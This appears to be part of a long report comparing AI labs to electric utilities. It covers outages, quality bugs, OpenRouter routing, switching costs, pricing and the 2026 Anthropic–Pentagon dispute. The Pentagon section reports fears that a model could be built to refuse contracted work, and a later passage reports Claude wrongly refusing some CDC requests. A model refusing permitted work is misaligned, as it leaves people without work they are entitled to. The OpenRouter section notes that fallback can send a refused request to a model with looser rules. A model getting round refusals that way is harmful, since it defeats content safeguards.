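At the August rate, Claude's website and apps would be unavailable for about as many hours a year as electricity was in Puerto Rico in 2025. EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026) reports an average of 36 hours without power on the island, plus 23 from major events. Claude's availability had been lower earlier in the year. On 10 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported 98.82 per cent for the same service, equivalent to 103 hours of downtime a year.

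The rows of the table are only roughly comparable because each publisher measures downtime differently. SAIDI leaves out momentary interruptions, usually those of five minutes or less. Anthropic's page separates major outages, partial outages and "degraded performance". It runs on Atlassian's Statuspage software, which by default counts a major outage in full, a partial outage at 30 per cent and degraded performance not at all. Under those defaults, a two-hour partial outage counts as 36 minutes of downtime.

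OpenAI's figure combines all its subscription tiers, models and types of error, and the company warns that an individual customer's experience may differ. Such an average can hide a serious outage that affects only one group. If a model that handled a tenth of all requests failed completely for ten hours, the average would show a loss of one hour.

The choice of method can reverse the ranking. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT vs. Claude* treats a service as down whenever its status page has any incident open, which gives 90-day uptime of 73 per cent for ChatGPT and 80 per cent for Claude. This method counts problems that stop nobody from using a model. One notice in Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), about declined payments on certain American business Mastercards, stayed open for almost four days in November 2026.

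Serious failures have continued in 2026. On the night of 2 June, programmers using Codex received a message that normally means a customer has sent too many requests, although they had not, according to OpenAI's incident report (2026). The fault also disrupted ChatGPT logins and slowed the API, and it lasted about two and a quarter hours. On 25 July, ChatGPT, Codex and the API failed together in the company's fourth incident in four days (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together*, 2026).

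On 13 November a fault at Anthropic disrupted the Claude apps, the API and Claude Code for about two and a half hours (Anthropic, 2026). Some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late, and others did not run at all. Customers whose agents work unattended may therefore not notice a failure until they find the work missing.

### What the contracts pay

Most of the labs' customers have no uptime guarantee, but the labs have sold guarantees to customers who reserve capacity in advance. OpenAI introduced its Scale Tier in 2024 with a commitment to 99.9 per cent uptime, and Anthropic's Priority Tier had a target of 99.5 per cent in 2025.

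Amazon promises 99.9 per cent uptime each month in its standard agreement for Bedrock, through which companies can use Claude and other models. If uptime falls below that, the customer can claim a credit of 10 per cent of the month's bill. The credit rises to 25 per cent if uptime is below 99 per cent and to the whole bill if it is below 95 per cent.

Suppose a customer with those terms had an outage like OpenAI's, in which a quarter of requests failed for six hours. That is equivalent to losing 1.5 hours in a 720-hour month, so uptime would be 99.79 per cent and the credit 10 per cent. On a monthly bill of $10,000, the customer would get $1,000 off future bills. If ten programmers earning $60 an hour could not work for those six hours, the customer would lose $3,600 in wages. The credit gives the supplier a reason to avoid outages, but it does not insure the customer against the losses they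 cause.

Electricity customers do not get much more compensation. American utilities' terms of service generally exclude damages for ordinary interruptions. In Britain, network companies must pay households a fixed sum if they are without power for 12 hours in normal weather. Customers' main protection is the regulator, which can see each company's reliability record and consider it when setting prices. AI labs choose their own reliability measures and how to publish them.

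### Worse answers without an outage

Uptime also counts a wrong answer as a success, as long as it arrives. For several weeks in August and September 2025, Claude stayed online but gave some customers worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three separate faults.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. Only 0.8 per cent of requests were affected until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers misdirected many more. The share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the original, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

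The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question. Anthropic introduced it on 25 August and reversed it on 2 September.

The third bug was the hardest to find. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks from the likely ones. Because the model is spread over many chips, the software has to compare probabilities from different places. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could disagree about which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped from the choices. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second error, in a shortcut for finding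 the most likely tokens. This error appeared only with certain batch sizes and model settings, so the same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

Low voltage is easy to notice because lights dim along the whole street at once. Anyone can also use a cheap meter to check that the supply to a building is within the American standard, which is about 5 per cent either side of 120 volts. A model's answers have no such standard value and vary even when everything works, so a customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether it came from a fault or from normal variation.

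Even the lab needs many tests to detect the difference. Suppose it runs 500 test tasks, and healthy servers pass 80 per cent of them while faulty servers pass 60 per cent. Chance moves the result by about 1.8 percentage points between runs. If faulty servers handle 0.8 per cent of requests, the pass rate falls by 0.16 points, and the lab would need about 250,000 tasks to be reasonably sure of detecting the fall. Even if they handle 16 per cent, the pass rate falls by 3.2 points, which could still be chance.

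Anthropic gave other reasons for its slowness. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so tests did not reveal the damage. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to customers' conversations, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different systems. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient.

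Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers have to take this largely on trust, since a deliberate cut in quality would look much like a bug to them. They can still learn of some faults from status notices. One notice, which StatusGator copied and classed as minor, told Opus 4.1 users that they might have seen "lower intelligence".

### When several suppliers fail together

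A customer with accounts at two labs is safer only if the labs fail at different times. Suppose each lab is down 0.5 per cent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, their outages will overlap for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each lab's downtime comes from a shared cause, the overlap will be about 4.6 hours a year, roughly 20 times as long.

Outages at different labs often share a cause because the labs rely on many of the same companies. On 12 June 2025, two days after OpenAI's outage, a faulty policy update at Google Cloud disrupted services around the world, and some people could not log in to ChatGPT. On 18 November 2025, the network company Cloudflare, which filters traffic for much of the web, sent a faulty file to its own machines. Users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although nothing was wrong with either lab's models.

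Labs are also linking their models to other companies' software, and a fault in that software can disrupt several labs' services at once. These links, called connectors, let a model read a customer's email, calendar and files. On 12 November 2026, the Claude and ChatGPT connectors to Microsoft 365, an office software suite, stopped working properly. Anthropic traced the errors to a fault at Microsoft and recorded that they lasted just over 24 hours. OpenAI's notice was open for about 30 hours. Both labs' models were available for other work, but customers who wanted an AI to search their Outlook mailbox gained nothing by switching between them.

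Services that fail at the same time do not always share a cause. On 3 September 2026 users reported outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. OpenAI's outage lasted about two hours and affected most of its services, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). A fault at a common supplier could explain the overlap, but so could users rushing from one failed service to the next. Large blackouts spread in the same way, because when one power line fails, its load moves to other lines and can overload them. A lab can defend itself more easily than a grid operator can, because it can turn away the newcomers and keep serving its own customers.

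## OpenRouter: switching between models

A customer can get through one lab's outage by keeping a second lab's model ready. OpenRouter, which Karpathy compared to a transfer switch, sells access to both through one account. In late 2025 it offered more than 300 models from over 60 companies, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). Customers pay a 5.5 per cent fee when they buy credit, then use the models at the suppliers' own prices.

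### How the router handles a request

Each lab's API expects requests in a slightly different form. OpenRouter accepts a single form and translates it for whichever supplier will answer. The request contains the name of a model, the messages so far and some optional settings. A programmer can move from Claude to GPT by changing the model name.

OpenRouter does not preserve every setting when it translates a request for another supplier. Its *Prompt Caching* explains that a mark telling OpenAI to cache a passage also works at Anthropic, but the storage time the customer asked for does not carry over. Some suppliers ignore settings they don't support, though a customer can tell OpenRouter to avoid those suppliers.

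Many models have several hosts, meaning companies that run the model on their servers. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes how the software chooses between them. It puts any host with significant outages in the last 30 seconds at the back of the queue. It then picks one of the cheapest remaining hosts at random, giving each a weight that falls steeply with its price:

weight = 1 ÷ price²

Suppose three reliable hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so they get about 73, 18 and 8 per cent of requests. If the $2 host has just had trouble, the $1 host gets 90 per cent and the $3 host 10 per cent, and the router tries the $2 host only if the other two fail.

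Customers can change these rules. They can ask for the fastest host, which OpenRouter identifies from the last five minutes of traffic, or set a maximum price, in which case the request fails if every host charges more. The default settings allow hosts that store customers' text and may train models on it, but customers can exclude these hosts. Each restriction leaves fewer hosts to fall back on.

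If every host of a model fails, OpenRouter can try a different model, but only if the customer has listed one. OpenRouter leaves this fallback off by default because it "changes which model answers".

OpenRouter can switch a request to another model because of an outage, a usage limit, a prompt that is too long or a refusal on content grounds. A request that one lab's model declines can therefore go to a model with looser rules. The customer pays the price of whichever model answered, according to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*. OpenRouter also offers an automatic mode that picks a model for each prompt.

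These defences work only when a request returns an error. If a model returns nonsense without an error, the router counts it as a success. The router itself can also fail, as it did for about 50 minutes in August 2025 because of a database fault.

### The same model from another host

Switching hosts for the same model is the closest thing in AI to changing electricity supplier. It is easiest with open models. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open models with at least ten hosts each in late 2025, while most closed models had only one. Anthropic's models had several hosts, including Amazon and Google, but all of them charged nearly the same price. A Claude customer could therefore switch hosts during an outage but would save little money by switching.

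Hosts of the same open model differ in speed as well as price. About 14 per cent of hosts ran more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. Some run a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. A 4-bit version needs a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, but it may answer some prompts worse. Customers can ask OpenRouter for a particular precision, and the options include "unknown".

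Changing host in the middle of a conversation also loses the cache. At the end of the example coding session on Opus 5.5, a switch would raise the cost of reading the next step's input from 4 cents to 80. OpenRouter therefore keeps sending a conversation to the same host until it has been idle for an hour.

### What a different model costs

A different model starts without the cache too. Customers who switch back and forth lose less, because the first model's cache may still be there when they return. LiteLLM's *Auto Router Prompt Caching Benchmark* found that 97 per cent of 4,684 such returns came within five minutes, the shortest common storage time. LiteLLM makes routing software, so it has an interest in this result. The figure also doesn't cover a customer's first move to a new model.

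Customers also lose some of the work they put into their prompts when they switch models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for seven models on chess puzzles and tested each one, unchanged, on seven other models. The transferred prompts helped in 31 of the 49 pairings, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. The prompt that helped its own model most hurt five of the seven others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes a similar test on logical inference, where transferred prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average. These losses are small, but a customer can't predict them without testing.

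Switching models partway through a conversation has larger effects. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) covered every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two tests. In each pairing, one model wrote every reply except the last, which the second model wrote. The study compared the result with what the second model achieved when it wrote all the replies itself.

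In one test, each message added a rule that the answer had to follow, such as a maximum length. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 7.6 points worse when it took over from GPT-5 nano, while GPT-5 nano did 13.1 points better when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weak model apparently benefits from a strong model's example. Of the 72 handovers in this test, 18 had a statistically significant effect; chance alone would produce about four. The paper recommends that companies replay old conversations through a backup model before relying on it.

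Agents are harder to move, because developers build software around the model. *Build or Adopt?* (Khoee, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Volvo agent that tests the touchscreens in the company's vehicles. Its developers tuned its instructions and sequence of steps to the model they were using. A new model might stop too early or repeat an action, so they have to revise the software with each new generation of models.

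The researchers compared this agent with two general-purpose ones, Claude Code and OpenCode. All three used the same tools, which the general-purpose agents reached through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. On 66 of Volvo's tests, the general-purpose agents succeeded about as often, though less consistently. Their tokens cost 2.6 to 10.7 times as much per task, but their total monthly cost, including engineers' time, was 3 to 66 per cent lower. Keeping a custom agent up to date can therefore cost more than the tokens it saves. But a general-purpose agent can bring its own lock-in. Claude Code ran only Anthropic's models in this study, while OpenCode also ran OpenAI's.

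Switching models can also require tests and approvals. Suppose a company tries a cheaper model on 500 sample jobs at $1.08 each, and an employee earning $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each result. The trial costs about $5,540. If the new model halves the token bill, a company that spends $10,000 a month recovers that cost in about five weeks. A company that spends $500 a month needs 22 months, but developers stop serving a model after a median of 16 months. Companies with sensitive data may also need their lawyers and security staff to approve both the new lab and OpenRouter.

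### What customers did

If customers saw models as interchangeable, they would buy the cheapest one that scored well enough. In their working paper, Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found a price gap of about 90 per cent between open and closed models. The gap stayed between 85 and 91 per cent whichever other factors they controlled for. They took prices and usage from OpenRouter's website and archived copies of it, mostly covering 2025.

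Even so, most tokens went to closed models. The working paper says the open share stayed "consistently below 30%", but its chart shows 25 per cent in January 2025, 45 per cent in August and 25 per cent in December. Aubakirova and colleagues, who had records of individual requests, put the open share at about a third in late 2025. They work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Open models' share of spending must have been far smaller. If they supplied a quarter of the tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would have accounted for about 3 per cent of spending.

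Customers changed models often. The ten most popular models of December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of all use that month, up from about 30 per cent in September, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year.

OpenRouter users who switched models did not always switch labs. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use of 249 models between January and April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models hardly changed. When Google released the cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, use of comparable models did not fall, which suggests it attracted new work.

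Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a frontier version lost most of its market share to other developers over its first year. The two findings are compatible because Fradkin looked at the weeks around a release, when a lab's own customers upgrade. He also counted tokens, which fall more slowly than market share when the market is growing.

Fradkin also found that popular programming apps, such as Cline and Roo Code, used several labs' models at once, which economists call multihoming. But each app has thousands of users, and each user may favour a single model. Demirer and colleagues examined usage company by company, with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In mid-2023 more than 75 per cent of companies used only one model in a given month, and by mid-2025 just over half did. Most of those using two or more still put over 90 per cent of their tokens through one. Demirer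 and colleagues think these companies were mainly experimenting with the others.

Azure did not sell Anthropic's or Google's models at the time, so a company that bought Claude elsewhere could appear to use only OpenAI's models. The true share of companies using several labs was therefore probably higher.

Aubakirova and colleagues offer another explanation for why users stay with a model. They grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model and counted how many were still active later. About 40 per cent of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher share than among those who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these customers had a problem no earlier model could solve, built their systems around the first one that could, and then had little reason to move. That is plausible, but early users may just be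 keener, and the study counted anyone who made a single request as active. Some people who left DeepSeek's models came back after trying others, so moving can't have been very difficult for them.

### Two estimates of price sensitivity

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in quantity bought for a one per cent change in price. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 1.11, ignoring the minus sign. Aubakirova and colleagues report that a 10 per cent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. The two studies measure different things.

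The lower figure comes from a trend line through many different models. In that data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet customers used it about 50 per cent more. The better model was both more expensive and more popular, which hides the effect of price. Anthropic therefore can't use the comparison to estimate how many customers it would lose by raising the price of 3.7 Sonnet.

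Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing hosts of the same open model. They measured how a host's sales changed when its price moved relative to the other hosts' prices on the same day. When they did not adjust for which model each host sold, the estimate fell to 0.55, so the same bias appears in their data.

The elasticity estimate has a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5, so demand could be slightly inelastic. Customers can move between hosts more easily than they can give up AI or change model, so the response of the whole market must be weaker. Some of the measured response also comes from the router's pricing rule, which gives a small host about 23 per cent more of the automatically routed requests when it cuts its price by 10 per cent, without any customer making a decision.

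The effect of a price cut follows from the formula:

new use ÷ old use = (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity)

| After a 10% price cut | Elasticity | Change in use | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend across different models | 0.06 | +0.6% | –9.4% |
| Hosts of the same open model | 1.1 | +12% | +1% |
| The router's pricing rule alone | 2 | +23% | +11% |

At an elasticity of 1.1, the cut barely raises revenue and probably lowers profit. If a seller spends 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue, as Anthropic does, its revenue would rise from $100 to $101 while its serving costs would rise from $15 to $16.80.

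An elasticity of 1.1 is surprisingly low for hosts selling the same model. If tokens from different hosts were as alike as kilowatt-hours, a small price cut should win most of the business. Many developers probably choose a host once and don't check prices every day, so the response over a year could be much larger. Over a year, customers also have more time to find new uses for cheaper tokens.

### Customers who aren't on OpenRouter

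Like Zhang and colleagues' data, the OpenRouter figures in these studies come mostly from software developers and leave out the labs' own products and companies with negotiated contracts. Many of the developers work at young companies. Role-play made up about 15 per cent of tokens in late 2025. The figures also leave out models that companies run themselves, and Fradkin notes that some popular programming tools, such as Cursor, did not appear to use OpenRouter.

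OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. It handled just over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Azure's AI service processed in the second quarter alone.

A company that has settled on one lab has little reason to pay OpenRouter 5.5 per cent for the ability to switch labs. Azure's customers are more typical of large companies, and they concentrate on one model, which suggests that they switch less often than OpenRouter's users.

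### Power over prices

The leading labs' models are close substitutes for answering a single question, and a customer can try all of them in a minute. They are much less interchangeable once a company has tuned its prompts, built an agent and tested the results. The same open model is interchangeable between hosts, apart from differences in speed and numerical precision.

Labs can therefore charge more than a commodity supplier could. In spring 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Gemini also scored higher on a well-known programming test, 72.9 per cent against 60.4, but customers on OpenRouter used Claude more. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, or that the apps worked better with it. Either reason would let Anthropic charge more than its rivals, but competitors can copy a better model sooner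 than customers can rebuild their software.

This evidence comes from 2025, when open models were further behind. Aubakirova and colleagues expected customers to become more sensitive to price as the quality gap closed. Kimi K3 has since narrowed the gap, and Anthropic has given up some revenue through price cuts and discounts.

Labs seldom use their market power to raise the price of a model already on sale. In an average week, the price changed for 0.9 per cent of closed models' tokens, compared with 10.5 per cent of open models' tokens. A lab that wants to charge more usually releases a better model at a higher price, as OpenAI did with Astra, and lets customers decide whether the improvement is worth moving for.

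## Anthropic, the Pentagon and utility law

Customers can leave a lab, and a lab can also turn customers away or restrict what they do with its models. An electricity company, by contrast, has a duty to serve everyone in its territory, whether they run a hospital or a missile factory. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude without two restrictions, and the government responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using it.

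### The two restrictions

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic underwent 18 months of vetting to get clearance for classified projects, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model authorised in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026).

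Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That would have come close to a utility's duty to serve, though with only one customer. Judge Lin later pointed out that the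 threats contradicted each other, because one implied that the company was a danger and the other that it was essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

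### The arguments on each side

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be deadly. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said Anthropic was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth objected that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote a four-page memo that became the government's main justification. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that it had asked for a role in approving operations. He later said that in December 2025 Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its rules if officials called the company. A commander could not reasonably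 wait for a supplier's permission during an operation, so the Pentagon had a fair reason to buy from someone else.

The evidence contradicted his claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its two restrictions were therefore contract terms that it could not enforce technically. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. That is possible, but the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on distrust of Anthropic in particular.

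Electricity customers don't have this worry, because a power company can't make electricity that won't power a radar. A model's behaviour depends on how its developer trained it, and buyers can't be sure what it will do by inspecting its weights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made the best version of the Pentagon's argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticised the August decision for overlooking the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". But he accepted that a company may decline the government's business.

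### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Suspends the bans while the case continues |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Declines to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
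| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In August, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos.

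The Washington court considered a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In April, its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and within its contract, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

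On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

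For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work, but civilian agencies can use it. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, was offering Claude to agencies for $1 per user until 31 October, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). A regulated power company could not normally offer one customer such a price while charging its other customers the full rate.

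The two courts disagreed about how far the government could go in excluding a supplier, but neither case depended on whether Anthropic had to serve the Pentagon. Judge Lin treated the Pentagon as free to choose its AI supplier, and Anthropic was free to stop dealing with it, as is normal in business. Utility law protects customers who have no other supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many.

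### Moving off Claude

In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior official who thought rival models were "just behind" Claude for specialised government work. Agencies quickly removed Claude where staff used it as a chatbot. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week.

Switching took much longer for military software. Palantir had used Claude to build prompts and workflows for Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and helps choose targets. According to a source cited in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026), Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software.

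In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that installing another model was the easy part. Engineers had to separately remove each connection between Claude and other software, and the replacement had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that staff who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would miss the new model's.

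The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to stop using Claude. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and Grok to an internal AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It stopped using Claude in early October, more than seven months after Trump's order. It had aimed for the end of August but found Claude in too many systems, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Many OpenRouter customers, by comparison, move to a new model within weeks.

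One Anthropic partner also switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic feared that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, far more than the Pentagon contract was worth, although the March injunction limited the damage. The company still warned in its October filing that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

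The Pentagon's new suppliers also set conditions. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. It first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash, according to Scientific American.

### What customers may do with a model

Every Anthropic customer has to accept a usage policy that lists prohibited uses of Claude. Commercial customers are also subject to automatic checks that look for harmful activity and can sometimes block it. These checks can stop legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

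Anthropic also refuses some customers because of who owns them. Since September 2025 it has barred companies majority-owned from China or other countries it does not serve, wherever they operate. It has estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. On third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, that would be $850 million to $1.2 billion, so a lab that enforces its rules strictly gives up revenue.

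A lab has better reasons than a power company to ask what customers use its product for. A model can itself write a fraudulent email or find a security hole in a network, whereas electricity only powers a machine that somebody else made. In commercial use, the lab's systems also process the request and can often recognise its purpose, while an electricity meter records only the quantity used.

Utilities do sometimes cut off customers for how they use the service, but the law, rather than the company, determines when. For example, a 1961 American law requires a telephone company to disconnect a line when the police notify the company in writing that someone is using the line for illegal gambling. A similar arrangement for AI would have changed the Pentagon dispute. If Congress banned autonomous killing and mass surveillance by AI, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude both. Without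 such a ban, a duty to serve would have required Anthropic to supply the Pentagon for those purposes.

### Spellbook and Cursor

A lab can also compete with its own customers. Spellbook, a Canadian company, sells software that drafts and reviews contracts (McLauchlan, 2026, *Spellbook aims to write and renew the world's contracts with AI*). It bought models for this software from Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic released legal plug-ins for Claude. One rates non-disclosure agreements green, yellow or red and suggests changes, at no extra charge to subscribers who pay $20 or more a month (Hassid, 2026, *Claude for Legal*). Forbes reported in November that Spellbook had since moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI.

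Suppose a lawyer reviews 200 contracts a month, and each uses 20,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. At Opus 5.5's list prices, a software company would pay Anthropic $28 for the lawyer's tokens. If the company charged $20 to match the Claude subscription, it would lose $8 before paying its own staff. Anthropic spends an average of 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving its models, so it would spend about $4 on the same lawyer and keep about $16. Economists call this a price squeeze. Spellbook can still charge more than Anthropic if its software does the job better, but its supplier controls one of its largest costs.

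Electricity companies have tried to hold back competitors that depended on them. When some of the towns that Otter Tail Power served in Minnesota and the Dakotas wanted to set up their own electricity systems, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other producers' power over its lines. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that this broke antitrust law. Unlike those towns, which needed Otter Tail's lines, Spellbook could buy from another lab.

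Spellbook still had the same problem after moving, though. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (September 2026) describes a version of the company's best model for law firms and legal software companies. OpenAI offers that model to companies like Spellbook, but it also sells ChatGPT directly to law firms.

Unlike a utility, a lab can also cut off a paying customer because a rival has bought it. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX, the new owner of the programming tool Cursor, that it planned to stop supplying Cursor with models, and proposed a cutoff date of 12 November. The 76 days' notice was the longest its contract allowed, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). Anthropic's terms also gave it grounds to drop Cursor, but it had a strong reason not to because it buys computing capacity from SpaceX.

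### The case for utility law

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make the legal case in "An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence". They describe the industry as a stack, with chips at the bottom, then cloud computing, then models, and applications such as Spellbook's at the top. Each layer depends on those below it, and only a few companies operate in the lower ones. High fixed costs make it hard for newcomers to enter, and a company that controls one layer can favour its own business in the next.

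They propose remedies from the law of utilities and networks. A non-discrimination rule would require a supplier to offer similar customers, including its own subsidiaries, the same terms. Structural separation would stop a company that owns one layer from competing in another. They also propose public options, meaning computing or models that the government provides alongside private ones.

In their 2024 working paper *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among the leading labs but thought it might not last. They stress economies of scale, because a growing lab can spread the cost of training over more customers, and economies of scope, because one model can do many kinds of work. If a legal model and a programming model cost $7 billion each, and a general model that does both costs $10 billion, building the general model saves $4 billion.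 These savings help explain why the labs keep entering their customers' markets.

Korinek and Vipra worry mainly that the market could tip, with one lab's lead bringing it customers and money that widen the lead further. They also worry about labs combining with companies above or below them in the supply chain. In a 2023 version of the paper, they went further and argued that the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly. They recommended that antitrust authorities keep the market open to new entrants and stop a monopoly in models from spreading to the businesses that use them. The market has not tipped so far, as the changes of leader on OpenRouter and Moonshot's progress show.

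A non-discrimination rule would help Spellbook, because Anthropic would have to charge its own legal product the same price for tokens as Spellbook. But the regulator would have to work out the internal price at a company that sells everything in one subscription. Separation would be simpler to enforce, but lawyers would lose a cheap plug-in, and a lab might have to sell off its programming tools as well. A public model would suit a customer like the Pentagon, which could then decide for itself how to use it. The military could also run an open-weight model on its own servers, with no supplier to object, though the best American one is about six months behind the frontier.

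The Pentagon dispute suggests another objection to regulating AI labs as utilities, besides Goldstein and Salib's objections about cheap entry and lost investment. Utility law gives the government power over a company's customers and prices, and the government is also a large customer. Officials who could set a lab's allowed profit could have put pressure on Anthropic more quietly than with a public ban, and in a way that is harder to challenge in court.

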